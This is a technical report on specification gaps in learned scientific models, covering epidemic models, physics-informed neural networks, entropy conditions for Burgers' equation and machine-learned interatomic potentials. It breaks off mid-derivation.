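# Specification gaps in learned scientific models: how omitted constraints produce confident but wrong predictions

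## What is a specification gap?

A learned scientific model is a computer program that predicts how some part of nature behaves, using patterns learned at least partly from data, whereas older models used equations that people derived by hand. Such models are used to predict the weather, the motion of atoms, and how a drug molecule sits in a protein. Their builders specify what a good model must do, which includes fitting certain measurements, perhaps conserving mass, and predicting well on data set aside for a final test. A specification gap exists when a model can meet all of these requirements and still make wrong predictions because the builders left out a requirement that mattered.

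Learned models differ in how much their builders fix beforehand. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, compares four kinds. In the first, an engineer writes down the whole differential equation, for example for heat flow, and uses data only to estimate a constant such as conductivity. Sparse identification methods pick a few terms for the equation from a library the user supplies. A neural ordinary differential equation puts a neural network in the equation's place. Neural operators drop the equation and learn the map from an input, such as a force or a heat source, straight to the response, such as a displacement or a temperature.

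One common use for such models is emulation, in which a learned model imitates a slower physics-based simulation. Hogg and Villar (2024) discuss this and other uses in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* They point out that a model is considered good in machine learning if it predicts held-out data well, whereas natural scientists mostly want to know what lies behind the data. For example, the discovery that the Universe expands let astronomers predict the redshifts of new galaxies, and a network that only made those predictions would have met the machine learning standard. But the discovery mattered for what it revealed about the Universe's age and evolution.

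### What goes into a specification

The specification is everything that determines which models count as acceptable. It includes the training data, which cover the situations that someone measured or simulated. It also includes the loss, the score that training reduces, which is often the average squared difference between prediction and measurement. The architecture determines which functions the model can represent. A straight-line model, for example, cannot fit the curves that a large network can. The specification also includes any rules from physics that the builders impose and the test they run at the end.

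Imposed rules come in a soft and a hard version. With a soft constraint, breaking the rule costs something in training. The builder adds a penalty to the loss,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{physics}},$$

and the weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the rule binds, as *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026) sets out. If the rule is a threshold, the penalty stays at zero until the prediction crosses it.

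A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is trained so that its output satisfies a differential equation at sampled points or over small regions. *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?* (Fock, 2026) trains one on the heat equation, $\partial_t u = \alpha\, \partial_{xx} u$, where $u$ is the temperature and $\alpha$ the rate at which heat spreads. The loss adds up the squared misfit to 2,000 measurements, the squared violation of the equation at 2,400 points, and the squared errors at the boundaries and the starting time, with ten times the weight on the boundary and starting-time errors. Because training minimizes the total, it can accept a slightly larger violation of the equation in exchange for a slightly better fit to the measurements.

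A hard constraint rules out this trade-off, because no setting of the model's weights can break the rule. Suppose a network predicts only the flow across each wall between neighbouring cells. Whatever leaves one cell then enters the next, so the total mass stays fixed however wrong the predicted flows are. Other methods project the output onto the set of states that obey the law, an approach that *Learning Under Laws* (2025) contrasts with the penalties used in PINNs. But either kind of constraint enforces only the rule it states, so a model can conserve mass exactly and still move it to the wrong place.

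The last component is the held-out test, which uses data that the builders kept out of training but usually drew from the same source. This is a weak test by scientific standards. As Rowan points out, an engineer who looks up the stiffness of steel does not need to know how far somebody stretched the test sample, because the equations of elasticity hold well beyond that point. A held-out test on more samples stretched by similar amounts would not check whether a model holds at larger stretches.

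### The acceptable set

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that the architecture can represent, $L(f)$ the loss of a function $f$ on the training and held-out data, $\varepsilon$ the largest loss the builders will tolerate, and $C_1, \dots, C_K$ the stated constraints, each with its own tolerance if it is soft. The acceptable set is

$$\mathcal{A} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } f \text{ satisfies } C_1, \dots, C_K \,\}.$$

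Now let $w$ be the true response of the world, $Q$ the set of queries that users will put to the model, and $\delta$ the error they can live with. A specification gap exists when

$$|f(q) - w(q)| > \delta \quad \text{for some } f \in \mathcal{A} \text{ and some } q \in Q.$$

An omitted constraint is a fact about the world that would have thrown such an $f$ out of $\mathcal{A}$.

The gap depends on $Q$, so the same model with the same specification may be safe to use for next week's forecast and unsafe for a question about policy. A gap can also exist when a particular trained model happens to be right. Nothing in the specification selected that model over its wrong neighbours, so it was right by luck, and the next training run may produce a wrong one.

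### Underspecification: one curve, two epidemics

The gap takes two forms. One is underspecification, in which a rule is missing, so too many models meet the specification, perhaps including the right one. A textbook epidemic model shows how this can happen even without a neural network.

The SIR model divides a population of size $N$ into susceptible, infected and recovered people ($S$, $I$ and $R$). Infected people pass the disease on at rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average:

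$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{I}{N} S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{I}{N} S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}.$$

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S \approx N$ and the middle equation simplifies to $dI/dt \approx (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections grow exponentially at the rate $r = \beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine the difference between $\beta$ and $1/D$, but not either value alone.

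Say the counts give $r = 0.2$ per day. The basic reproduction number $R_0$, the average number of people whom one case infects in a fully susceptible population, is $\beta D = 1 + rD$, and it changes with $D$. So does the peak. From a formula that Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak...*, derive, the largest share of the population infected at once is

$$I_{\text{peak}} = \frac{rD - \ln(1 + rD)}{1 + rD}$$

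if everyone starts out susceptible. Two values of $D$ then give two quite different epidemics:

| Infectious period $D$ | Transmission rate $\beta$ | $R_0$ | Infected at the peak | Transmission to block to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.4 per day | 2 | about 15% | 50% |
| 10 days | 0.3 per day | 3 | about 30% | 67% |

Both versions fit the early curve, and a hospital planner would want to know which one to expect. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (Weitz and Dushoff, 2014) explains why the longer infectious period goes with the larger epidemic. When each case lasts longer, fewer rounds of infection fit into the same few weeks, so each round must multiply cases by more to produce the same rise. The omitted constraint is the infectious period, a single number that doctors can estimate by following patients or households. Adding it to the specification rules out all but one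 row of the table.

More early case counts do little to make up for a missing constraint. Keeling and Dyson simulated an outbreak that peaked on day 50 and fitted the SIR model to progressively longer stretches of it. Up to day 40, the fits reliably recovered only the growth rate. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* also reports that the growth rate can be estimated first, and the transmission and recovery rates only much later. Even data from the complete epidemic may not determine the parameters. If health authorities miss an unknown share of cases and an unknown share of people were immune at the start, many combinations of the parameters give the same growth rate and the same final count of reported cases, according to *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*.

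This problem arose in England in December 2021, when the Omicron variant of the coronavirus arrived. Keeling and Dyson later reconstructed what a detailed model would have projected from the data up to each date, assuming that Omicron had the same infectious period and severity as the earlier Delta variant. The early versions fitted the available admissions well, but with data up to mid-December they projected peaks above 20,000 hospital admissions a day, far more than occurred. A version that also estimated Omicron's own characteristics mostly captured the true peak only once it had data up to 11 January. The infectious period explains only part of the error. Omicron was also milder, booster vaccinations sped up, and people changed their behaviour, which Keeling and Dyson consider arguably the largest factor.

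### Misspecification: the mechanism is absent

In the SIR example, $\mathcal{F}$ contained the correct function, but the data were not sufficient to identify it. Under misspecification, no function in $\mathcal{F}$ is correct because the builders left out a mechanism, yet the best of these functions fits the data well enough to be accepted.

Ebola spreads from the dead as well as the living, often at funerals. Among 701 patients with traced contacts in the 2014 West African epidemic, 67 reported contact only with people who had died of Ebola, and another 148 reported contact with both living cases and the dead. Several models in use at the time had no separate category for the infectious dead. Weitz and Dushoff found that models with and without this category could fit the same growth in cases. The model without it gave an $R_0$ of about 1.95, and adding transmission after death raised the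 estimate.

The size of the error depends on the assumptions. If 30% of transmission comes from the dead and burial takes four days, the formula gives roughly 2.06, which is a small error. The omission matters more when predicting what burial teams would achieve. Safe burials would remove that 30% of transmission, but a model without a category for the dead cannot represent them, so it may be useless for this prediction even if it is nearly right about how fast the disease is spreading.

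Fock's heat-equation experiment isolates the effect in a case where the true answer is known. The simulated sensor reads a sum of three processes that spread heat at different rates, but the model allows only one rate. With no noise, the PINN fits the temperature field closely, with an error of about 0.0005, yet its estimate of the rate is 30% off. With 7% noise in the measurements, the one-rate model's prediction error is smaller than the noise, so an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the problem, and the rate is still 30% off. Refitting the model on successive quarters of the observation period shifts the estimate by 27%, although the material never changes. Giving the model one rate per process nearly eliminates the error.

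Statisticians call the value such a fit settles on "pseudo-true", meaning the best answer available under a wrong model. Underspecified models tend to give different results when retrained, which is a warning sign. A misspecified model with one free constant gives no such warning, because it returns the same wrong value every time, and more data of the same kind only make that value more precise. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a review of misspecification in physics, acknowledges that a model can pass every available test of fit while its mechanism is wrong.

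Rowan shows both forms with small examples. Ten networks with different random starting weights, trained on the same noiseless data, agree inside the training region but disagree outside it. A straight line fitted to data from a parabola has one best slope and one best intercept, but it still doesn't match the parabola. Rowan concludes that a model generalises beyond its training conditions only if both its mathematical form matches that of the process behind the data and the data determine its parameters uniquely. He offers no proof, but says that a modeller with the wrong form would have to get "extraordinarily lucky" for the model to generalise.

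That seems too strict if read literally. Newton's mechanics has the wrong form by the standards of relativity but works very well for bridges. Rowan's definition of generalisation allows for such cases because the user chooses the error threshold $\delta$ and a limited region of interest $Q$. A model can close the gap without being true if it is right enough on the questions people will ask, but a good fit does not establish even that.

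Model builders can trade one form of the gap for the other. A rigid equation may be misspecified, while a flexible network that could represent nearly anything may be underspecified. *The Encoding-Learning Tradeoff in Scientific Machine Learning* (Vejandla, Joshi and colleagues) measured this tradeoff with 270 models of one chemical reaction-diffusion system. Hard-coding an incorrect piece of physics raised the forecast error by up to 6,400 times, while learning the same term from data raised it 1.7 times. The ratio is a worst case from a single system and will not carry over to others, but the asymmetry is a reason to be careful about which rules to build in. Hybrid models, which keep trusted equations and learn the rest, are one compromise. *Underspecification, inductive bias, and hybrid modeling* (Miller) discusses them as a way to constrain underspecified models.

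### Errors with other causes

A wrong prediction is not enough to diagnose a gap, because training may have failed instead. The acceptable set may contain only good functions, and the optimiser may have stopped before reaching any of them. The two problems can look much the same from outside. Fock found that a network halted early mimicked a wrong equation, and needed a second, analytic fit to tell the two apart. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A halted network needs more training, a wrong equation needs correcting, and an experiment that never excites the process of interest needs redesigning.

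Noise scatters measurements around the truth, and averaging more measurements reduces its effect. Fock's 30% error did not change with the noise level. Noise does make specification gaps harder to detect, because the builders must accept a larger $\varepsilon$, which more wrong functions satisfy.

Distribution shift is a change between the inputs a model saw in training and those it meets in use. Shift often exposes a specification gap, which may be why people confuse the two, but each can occur without the other. A heat-flow equation with the correct conductivity has no gap when the inputs shift, because it still works when the heat source is stronger than any in the training data. Fock's diffusion rate is wrong even on the data that produced it, so the gap exists without any shift.

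### One problem under several names

"Specification gap" is a descriptive label, not an established term in any field. Statisticians and epidemiologists speak of parameters that are not identifiable. Mathematicians who infer causes from effects call a problem ill-posed if a solution does not exist, is not unique, or changes sharply with small changes in the data; *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) lists these three failures. In machine learning, the Rashomon set contains all models whose error is within a tolerance of a reference model's, and predictive multiplicity is the disagreement among those models on individual cases. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) states these ideas formally.

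In software engineering, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a distinction similar to the one used here. It separates a requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, from a model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one. An example of a requirement gap is a request to store and retrieve values that omits that they should survive a crash. *The Specification Gap* (2026) uses the phrase "specification gap" for a different problem, the difficulty coding agents have in producing compatible parts of a program from incomplete instructions.

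### How the idea developed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the starting point for most current work in machine learning on specification gaps. The statistician Leo Breiman had already written in 2001 about the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit equally well, but the 2020 paper added a claim about practice. It defines a pipeline, meaning the whole procedure from data to tested model, as underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These predictors form a set $\mathcal{F}^*$, which is in effect the acceptable set with no stated constraints. A pipeline that checks only held-out accuracy returns an arbitrary member of this set.

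The first example is an SIR epidemic. The outbreak data came from the SIR equations themselves, which rules out misspecification, and $\beta$ and $D$ were fitted to the early infections by gradient descent. Two pairs of values matched those infections equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ in the search, which few people would think of as an assumption about disease.

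They then looked for the same effect in large networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same code, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict how well it would do on the pixelated images.

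The evidence of underspecification here is the spread between copies, not the fall from 76% to 20%, most of which was common to every copy. On another test, with everyday objects in unfamiliar settings, the spread was only about double that on the ordinary test. But the pattern also appeared in medicine, where ten classifiers of retinal photographs, identical except for some random starting weights, varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test.

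D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from what they call structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong answer. For example, doctors tend to draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so a classifier that looks for ink scores well in training, and every well-trained copy will learn to look for it. D'Amour and Heller (2021) later restated the idea of underspecification more plainly in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

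Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) tried to quantify the idea in *Predicting is not Understanding*. Their degree of underspecification is the fraction of the hypothesis class, by volume, occupied by the largest set of models that all have low training and validation error but make different predictions out of distribution. They defined it for tasks with two possible labels. Taken literally, the definition is too strict because it requires every pair of models in the set to disagree on nearly every new input, and with two labels, at least two of any three models must agree on each input. This report's definition, given above, therefore requires only that an acceptable model errs on a query that matters.

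This does not undermine their practical conclusion that, without further assumptions, accuracy inside the training domain cannot show which model will do best outside it. They also built a method to expose the problem by training several models at once and penalising them for relying on the same features. Many different models that all fit well are a sign that the task is underspecified, but choosing among them still takes outside information, such as expert knowledge or data from the new setting.

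Later studies have mostly examined where the arbitrary choice enters and what effects it has. In financial forecasting, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) finds that the choice of optimiser determines which of several functions with the same error a model learns. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models of similar accuracy give conflicting predictions on up to about half of the cases, and that this share varies widely with the source of randomness. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) works out how much more evidence researchers need, given the variation between seeds, to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another.

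A specification gap can affect the explanation drawn from a model as well as its predictions. In *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026), ten ordinary training runs on a breast-cancer data set pointed to certain genes as important. A search for equally good alternatives then found three models whose important genes did not overlap at all with those from the ordinary runs. Because the search was looking for such models, it does not show how often normal training would produce one. But a biologist who trained one accurate network and read off its gene list would have had no way of knowing that other lists were available.

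## How can a model obey an equation exactly and still give the wrong solution?

In the epidemic example, early case counts did not determine the answer. Requiring a model to satisfy a known differential equation doesn't always solve this problem. For a large class of equations in physics, the same starting state and boundary values allow many exact solutions, only one of which is physical, and identifying it requires a separate inequality. A builder who omits the inequality leaves a specification gap, even if the model never violates the equation.

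These equations are called hyperbolic conservation laws, and they describe gas flow and road traffic, among other things. The simplest nonlinear example is Burgers' equation,

$$u_t + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}u^2\right)_x = 0,$$

where the subscripts mean rates of change in time $t$ and position $x$. Here $u$ is the amount of some quantity per unit length, and $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$ is its flux, the rate at which it flows past a point. For smooth $u$ the equation is the same as $u_t + u\,u_x = 0$, which means that each value of $u$ travels at a speed equal to itself.

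### Weak solutions

Larger values travel faster, so they catch up with smaller values ahead of them. From the smooth starting curve $u = -\sin(\pi x)$, the profile becomes vertical at $t = 1/\pi$, and no smooth solution exists afterwards. The resulting jump is a shock wave in a gas or, in traffic, the back of a queue, where the density of cars changes abruptly.

At a jump $u_x$ does not exist, so the differential equation says nothing there. But the bookkeeping behind it still makes sense. Over any stretch of road and any period of time, the change in the amount of $u$ must equal what flowed in minus what flowed out:

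$$\int_{x_1}^{x_2} u(x,t_2)\,dx - \int_{x_1}^{x_2} u(x,t_1)\,dx = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} \left[\tfrac{1}{2}u(x_1,t)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}u(x_2,t)^2\right] dt.$$

A function that satisfies this balance for every choice of endpoints is a weak solution. Textbooks usually give an equivalent definition by multiplying the equation by a smooth "test function" $\varphi$, integrating by parts to move the derivatives from $u$ to $\varphi$, and requiring the result to hold for every $\varphi$.

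### One starting state, infinitely many solutions

Suppose $u$ starts at 0 everywhere left of $x = 0$ and at 1 everywhere to the right. One candidate solution keeps the jump and moves it to the right at speed $\tfrac{1}{2}$. To check that this conserves $u$, we can use the interval from $-1$ to $1$, which initially holds a total of 1. Nothing enters on the left, where the flux is 0, and $u$ flows out on the right at rate $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the interval should hold $1 - t/2$ at time $t$. It holds exactly that amount, because the jump has reached $x = t/2$ and $u = 1$ from there to $x = 1$. The same calculation works for any other interval. In general, a jump between $u_L$ and $u_R$ conserves $u$ if it moves at speed $(u_L + u_R)/2$.

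Another candidate is a fan, in which the jump spreads out into a slope: $u = 0$ for $x < 0$, $u = x/t$ for $0 < x < t$, and $u = 1$ for $x > t$. Inside the fan, $u_t = -x/t^2$ and $u\,u_x = x/t^2$, so the two terms cancel and the equation holds. Up to $t = 1$, the total of $u$ between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ is $1 - t/2$ for both the fan and the jump, so checking the total would not distinguish them.

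There are infinitely many more weak solutions. For any $a$ between 0 and 1, the jump can be split into one from 0 to $a$, moving at speed $a/2$, and another from $a$ to 1, moving at speed $(1+a)/2$. The jump in front is faster, so the two never collide, and each conserves $u$. Every choice of $a$ gives a different weak solution, and the smaller jumps can be split again.

The solutions give noticeably different predictions. At $x/t = 0.25$, for example at $x = 0.25$ when $t = 1$, the single jump gives $u = 0$, the fan gives $u = 0.25$, and the split jump with $a = 0.4$ gives $u = 0.4$. This is a pure case of underspecification. Enforcing conservation exactly, whether by a hard constraint or by projection, would not help, because all of these solutions already conserve $u$.

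### The entropy inequality

The fan is the physical solution. To rule out the others, mathematicians track a second quantity, called an entropy, which is a convex function $\eta(u)$ with its own flux $q(u)$, chosen so that $q' = \eta' f'$, where $f$ is the flux of $u$. For Burgers' equation, $\eta = u^2/2$ and $q = u^3/3$ are one such pair. Where the solution is smooth, this entropy is conserved as well. At jumps it may change, but only downwards:

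$$\eta_t + q_x \le 0.$$

(The sign is opposite to the one in thermodynamics. For a gas, the usual choice of $\eta$ is minus the density times the thermodynamic entropy, so a falling $\eta$ means a rising physical entropy.)

A jump moving at speed $s$ produces entropy at the rate $q(u_R) - q(u_L) - s\,[\eta(u_R) - \eta(u_L)]$. For the jump from 0 to 1 this is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = +\tfrac{1}{12},$$

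where the inequality allows only zero or less. For any jump that obeys conservation the formula simplifies to $(u_R - u_L)^3/12$, so every upward jump breaks the rule and every downward jump satisfies it.

| Solution | Value at $x/t = 0.25$ | Entropy produced per unit time |
|---|---|---|
| Single jump at speed 0.5 | 0 | $+0.083$ |
| Two jumps, at speeds 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.4 | $+0.023$ |
| Fan | 0.25 | 0 |

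Splitting the jump into $n$ equal steps reduces the violation to $1/(12n^2)$. A staircase with many small steps therefore produces only a small violation, but it is also close to the fan, so a penalty on this violation allows only small errors of this kind.

The inequality comes from friction. Real fluids have some viscosity, which adds a term $\varepsilon u_{xx}$ to the right-hand side of Burgers' equation and smooths out every jump. Multiplying the viscous equation by $u$ gives

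$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}u^2\right)_t + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}u^3\right)_x = \varepsilon\,(u\,u_x)_x - \varepsilon\,u_x^2.$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the first term on the right vanishes on average and the second can never be positive, so $\eta_t + q_x \le 0$. The physical solution is the limit of these viscous solutions. The unphysical jump, which rises from 0 to 1, is not such a limit, because a smooth wave travelling at speed $\tfrac{1}{2}$ between those values must satisfy $\varepsilon u_x = \tfrac{1}{2}u(u-1)$. The right side is negative for every $u$ between 0 and 1, so the wave can only slope downwards.

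Burgers' equation without viscosity also stays the same when time and space are both reversed. This reversal turns a physical shock from 1 down to 0 into the forbidden jump from 0 up to 1. The entropy inequality adds the direction of time that the equation lacks.

### Why ordinary PINNs fail at shocks

A standard PINN cannot simply learn the weak solution, because its loss squares the violation of the differential equation at individual points. A smooth network would replace a physical shock from 1 down to 0 with roughly a straight ramp of width $w$. On the ramp $u_x = -1/w$, and the violation is $(u - \tfrac{1}{2})u_x$. The integral of its square across the ramp is $1/(12w)$, so the loss grows without limit as the ramp narrows toward the correct solution. It is about 0.8 for a width of 0.1 and about 8 for a width of 0.01.

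*wPINNs* (De Ryck, Mishra and Molinaro, 2022) gives this as the reason conventional PINNs cannot be expected to work near shocks, and cites an error of about 24% for one with the sine-wave initial condition. The network itself can represent steep fronts well enough. In *Efficient Weak-Entropy PINN for Solving Hyperbolic Conservation Laws* (Gao, Huang and Di, 2026), a standard PINN did about as well as its rivals on a linear equation that simply carries a profile along, and fell behind only on nonlinear equations with shocks.

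The pointwise loss does happen to favour the correct fan over the unphysical jump, because it penalises the jump as heavily as a real shock and barely penalises the fan. Builders who switch to a loss based on the weak form to allow real shocks therefore also allow unphysical ones.

### Networks that settle on the wrong solution

Patel, Manickam and colleagues demonstrated this problem at Sandia National Laboratories in *Thermodynamically consistent physics-informed neural networks for hyperbolic systems* (2020). They divided space and time into cells and trained a network to minimise the squared imbalance of flow across each cell's boundary. They could also add a soft constraint that penalised any cell with positive entropy production. They first fitted the network to the unphysical jump between 0 and 1, then trained three copies with different weights on the entropy penalty.

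With a weight of 0 on the inequality, the network stayed at the jump. With weights of 0.01 and 1.0, it moved to the fan, and the two results were almost the same. This makes sense because the fan satisfies both conservation and the inequality, so training does not have to trade one off against the other, and any positive weight gives the fan a lower loss than the jump.

The experiment shows that the loss without the penalty does not rule out the wrong solution. Patel and colleagues put that solution in by hand, so the experiment did not test whether training would find it unaided.

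De Ryck and colleagues trained a network on the weak form alone, without first fitting it to any solution, using starting values of $-1$ on the left and $1$ on the right. The physical solution is again a fan, but the network converged to a stationary jump at $x = 0$, which conserves $u$ exactly and violates the entropy inequality. Gao and colleagues saw a similar failure with a different method and starting values of $-0.2$ and $0$. Their network converged to a moving jump without an entropy term and to the fan with one.

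A network trained without the inequality can still find the right solution. When Patel and colleagues trained a network without penalties on the Euler equations for a gas, it found the right solution, apart from overshoots at the shock. But on the Buckley–Leverett equation, which describes water pushing oil through rock, the unpenalised network got the speed of the shock wrong.

Average scores can hide this failure. On random initial conditions with two or three flat stretches, Gao and colleagues' method without the entropy term had an average error of 3.7% on Burgers' equation, compared with 8.6% for a standard PINN. Someone comparing those two figures would choose the weak form and might never notice that it turns some fans into jumps. Adding the entropy term reduced the error to 1.8%. The term made a much larger difference in two dimensions, where omitting it raised the relative error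 on a disc-shaped initial condition from 0.12 to 0.96.

### Enforcing a whole family of entropies

For Burgers' equation, a single entropy catches every bad jump. It may not be enough when the flux curve bends both ways, as it does for Buckley–Leverett. The standard remedy is a family of entropies named after the mathematician Stanislav Kružkov, one for each number $k$:

$$\eta_k(u) = |u - k|, \qquad q_k(u) = \operatorname{sgn}(u-k)\,\bigl(f(u) - f(k)\bigr).$$

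For a single conserved quantity, exactly one weak solution satisfies the inequality for every $k$. The jump from 0 to 1 in Burgers' equation produces $k(1-k)$ of the $k$-th entropy, so it violates the inequality for any $k$ strictly between 0 and 1. Cao, Li and Li (2026) explain in *A neural network method for scalar conservation laws with convergence rates* that the inequalities for $k$ above and below the solution's range together amount to the conservation law itself, so the full family enforces both the conservation law and the entropy condition.

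The wPINN method of De Ryck and colleagues enforces the entropy condition by training two networks against each other. One represents the solution, and the other represents the test function $\varphi$. The test function is adjusted to make the entropy violation as large as possible across a list of values of $k$, and the solution network is then trained to reduce the worst violation found. For the initial condition where the weak form alone had produced the standing jump, this method found the fan with an error of about 2% at the final time. For the sine-wave initial condition, its error was about 3% over the whole time period.

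Such adversarial training is slow and can be unstable. De Ryck and colleagues had to reset the test-function network at random during training and averaged their predictions over ten retrained networks. When Gao and colleagues ran another group's implementation of the method on Burgers' equation, with initial conditions made up of flat stretches, its error was 9.7%, worse than that of a standard PINN. That may partly reflect the implementation or its settings, but it suggests the method needs careful tuning.

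*Weak and entropy physics-informed neural networks for conservation laws* (Oubarka, Kissami and colleagues, 2026) does not use the second network. At each training step, its method samples boxes of various sizes in space and time (2,500 in the main Burgers tests) and computes the net flow of $u$ across each box's boundary. It also draws one random value of $k$ and penalises every box in which the $k$-th entropy increases. Another penalty discourages oscillations in the solution. The starting state is built into the formula for the output as a hard constraint.

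On a Burgers problem in which a fan catches up with a shock, the new method's average error was 0.8%, against 4.1% for the paper's version of the Sandia method and 15% for a standard PINN. The average covers three points in time, including the start, where the built-in starting state guarantees an error of zero, so it somewhat understates the new method's error at later times. On Buckley–Leverett, the new method's error was 0.5%, but a rival method based on an auxiliary network reached 0.7%, so the comparison does not show how much the Kružkov family contributed.

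### What the convergence result assumes

Oubarka and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the network's output $U$ and the true entropy solution $u$ at the final time $T$:

$$\|U(\cdot,T) - u(\cdot,T)\|_{L^1} \le K\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}^{1/4} + R^{1/2}\right).$$

The left side is the total absolute error over space, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy loss, and $R$ measures how much the sampled boxes miss. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ and $R$ both shrink to zero, the network converges to the physical solution.

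The theorem covers a single conserved quantity. It assumes that the network's values and their total variation (the sum of all the ups and downs across space) stay within fixed bounds. The penalty on wiggles encourages bounded variation but cannot guarantee it, although the variation did stay bounded in the reported runs. The proof uses boxes that tile space and time exactly and the worst $k$ in the whole range, while training uses random, overlapping boxes and one random $k$ per step. Nothing ensures that training will drive the entropy loss to zero, and a few of the largest networks tested failed to train properly.

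The power of one quarter makes the guarantee weak in practice, because halving that part of the bound takes a sixteenfold reduction in the entropy loss. The measured errors fell at roughly this slow rate. With boxes on a regular grid, a thousandfold drop in the total loss reduced the final error from about 0.058 to 0.010.

Cao and colleagues prove a stronger kind of result for a related loss, also for one conserved quantity. They show that networks with a small loss exist. They also show that, for solutions dominated by shocks, the error of the network that minimises the loss shrinks at least as fast as $h^{1/2}$, where $h$ is the cell size of a comparable grid. But gradient descent may not find that network.

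### Systems of equations

The Euler equations for a gas link several conserved quantities (mass, momentum and energy), and the theory for such systems is much less complete than for a single conserved quantity. De Ryck and colleagues point out that systems have no equivalent of Kružkov's infinite family of entropies. A model builder usually has one entropy to work with, and it is unclear whether enforcing it will lead training to the physical solution. Patel and colleagues note that, for a single conserved quantity, minimising the absolute violation of the equation provably recovers the viscous limit, but minimising the squared violation in general does not. For systems, they call the right choice "a largely open question".

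In two or more dimensions, even a model that enforced the equation and the entropy condition perfectly could give the wrong solution. *Non-uniqueness of admissible weak solutions to the two-dimensional barotropic compressible Euler system* (2026) considers a simplified gas whose pressure depends only on its density. In one dimension the entropy condition ensures a unique solution, but in higher dimensions it generally does not. The starting state can be as simple as two uniform regions separated by a straight line. The familiar solution varies only across the line, but *Failure of the least action admissibility principle* (2025) reports that, for some such starting states, mathematicians have used a technique called convex integration to construct infinitely many other solutions that vary in both directions and still satisfy the entropy condition.

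Mathematicians have looked for a further rule to exclude the extra solutions. One proposal is to choose the solution that dissipates entropy fastest, and another is to choose the one with the least action, a quantity from classical mechanics. *Admissibility criteria for convex integration fan solutions and contact discontinuities* (2026) reports that these rules can disagree. For some starting states, the entropy-rate rule ranks a constructed solution above the classical one with two shocks, while the action rules rank the classical one higher. For other starting states, the action rules also rank a constructed solution higher. *The local least action criterion fails as a selection criterion* (2026) reports that a local version of the least-action rule fails too. *On action rate admissibility criteria* (2025) concludes that entropy criteria "may not always serve as appropriate selection principles".

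This limits what tests on gases can establish. Oubarka and colleagues ran their method on the two-dimensional Euler equations with a single entropy, starting from four regions with different densities and velocities, and matched the density from a conventional solver to within 1.4%. They present these runs as checks of robustness, outside the scope of their theorem. The agreement means the network reached the same solution as the solver, but no theorem guarantees that this solution is the only admissible one. None of these studies reports a network converging to one of the constructed solutions, and a smooth network may represent them poorly. If one did converge to such a solution, a builder who had enforced both conservation and the entropy inequality would have no agreed criterion for rejecting it.

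## Can near-perfect energies and forces still simulate the wrong material?

Simulations of atoms can also have a specification gap. Training measures errors on single arrangements of atoms, but scientists want to know how a material behaves over millions of successive ones.

A machine-learned interatomic potential (MLIP) is a learned function that gives the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each one. The training examples usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation that is too slow for long simulations of large systems. For each arrangement, or configuration, $x$, DFT supplies the energy $V(x)$ and the forces $F(x) = -\nabla V(x)$. Training then adjusts a learned energy $\hat V$ and learned forces $\hat F$ to reduce

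$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\,|\hat V(x) - V(x)|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat F(x) - F(x)\|^2\,\right],$$

an average over the configurations that the material typically adopts. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two errors.

Scientists use the trained model for molecular dynamics. The computer calculates the forces, moves every atom for about a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds), and repeats this up to millions of times. A thermostat, usually some friction and random kicks, holds the temperature steady. With the true forces, a long enough run visits each configuration with its Boltzmann probability,

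$$\pi(x) \propto e^{-V(x)/kT},$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature $kT$ is about 26 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). Free energies and the conditions under which a material melts or changes its crystal form all depend on this distribution, which the loss never checks.

### Two ways to sample the wrong distribution

Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, ask whether a small loss guarantees that the simulation samples the right distribution. They prove that it does not, even if the errors are exponentially small in the number of atoms. They measure the sampling error by the total variation distance,

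$$\mathrm{TV}(\rho, \rho') = \sup_A |\rho(A) - \rho'(A)|,$$

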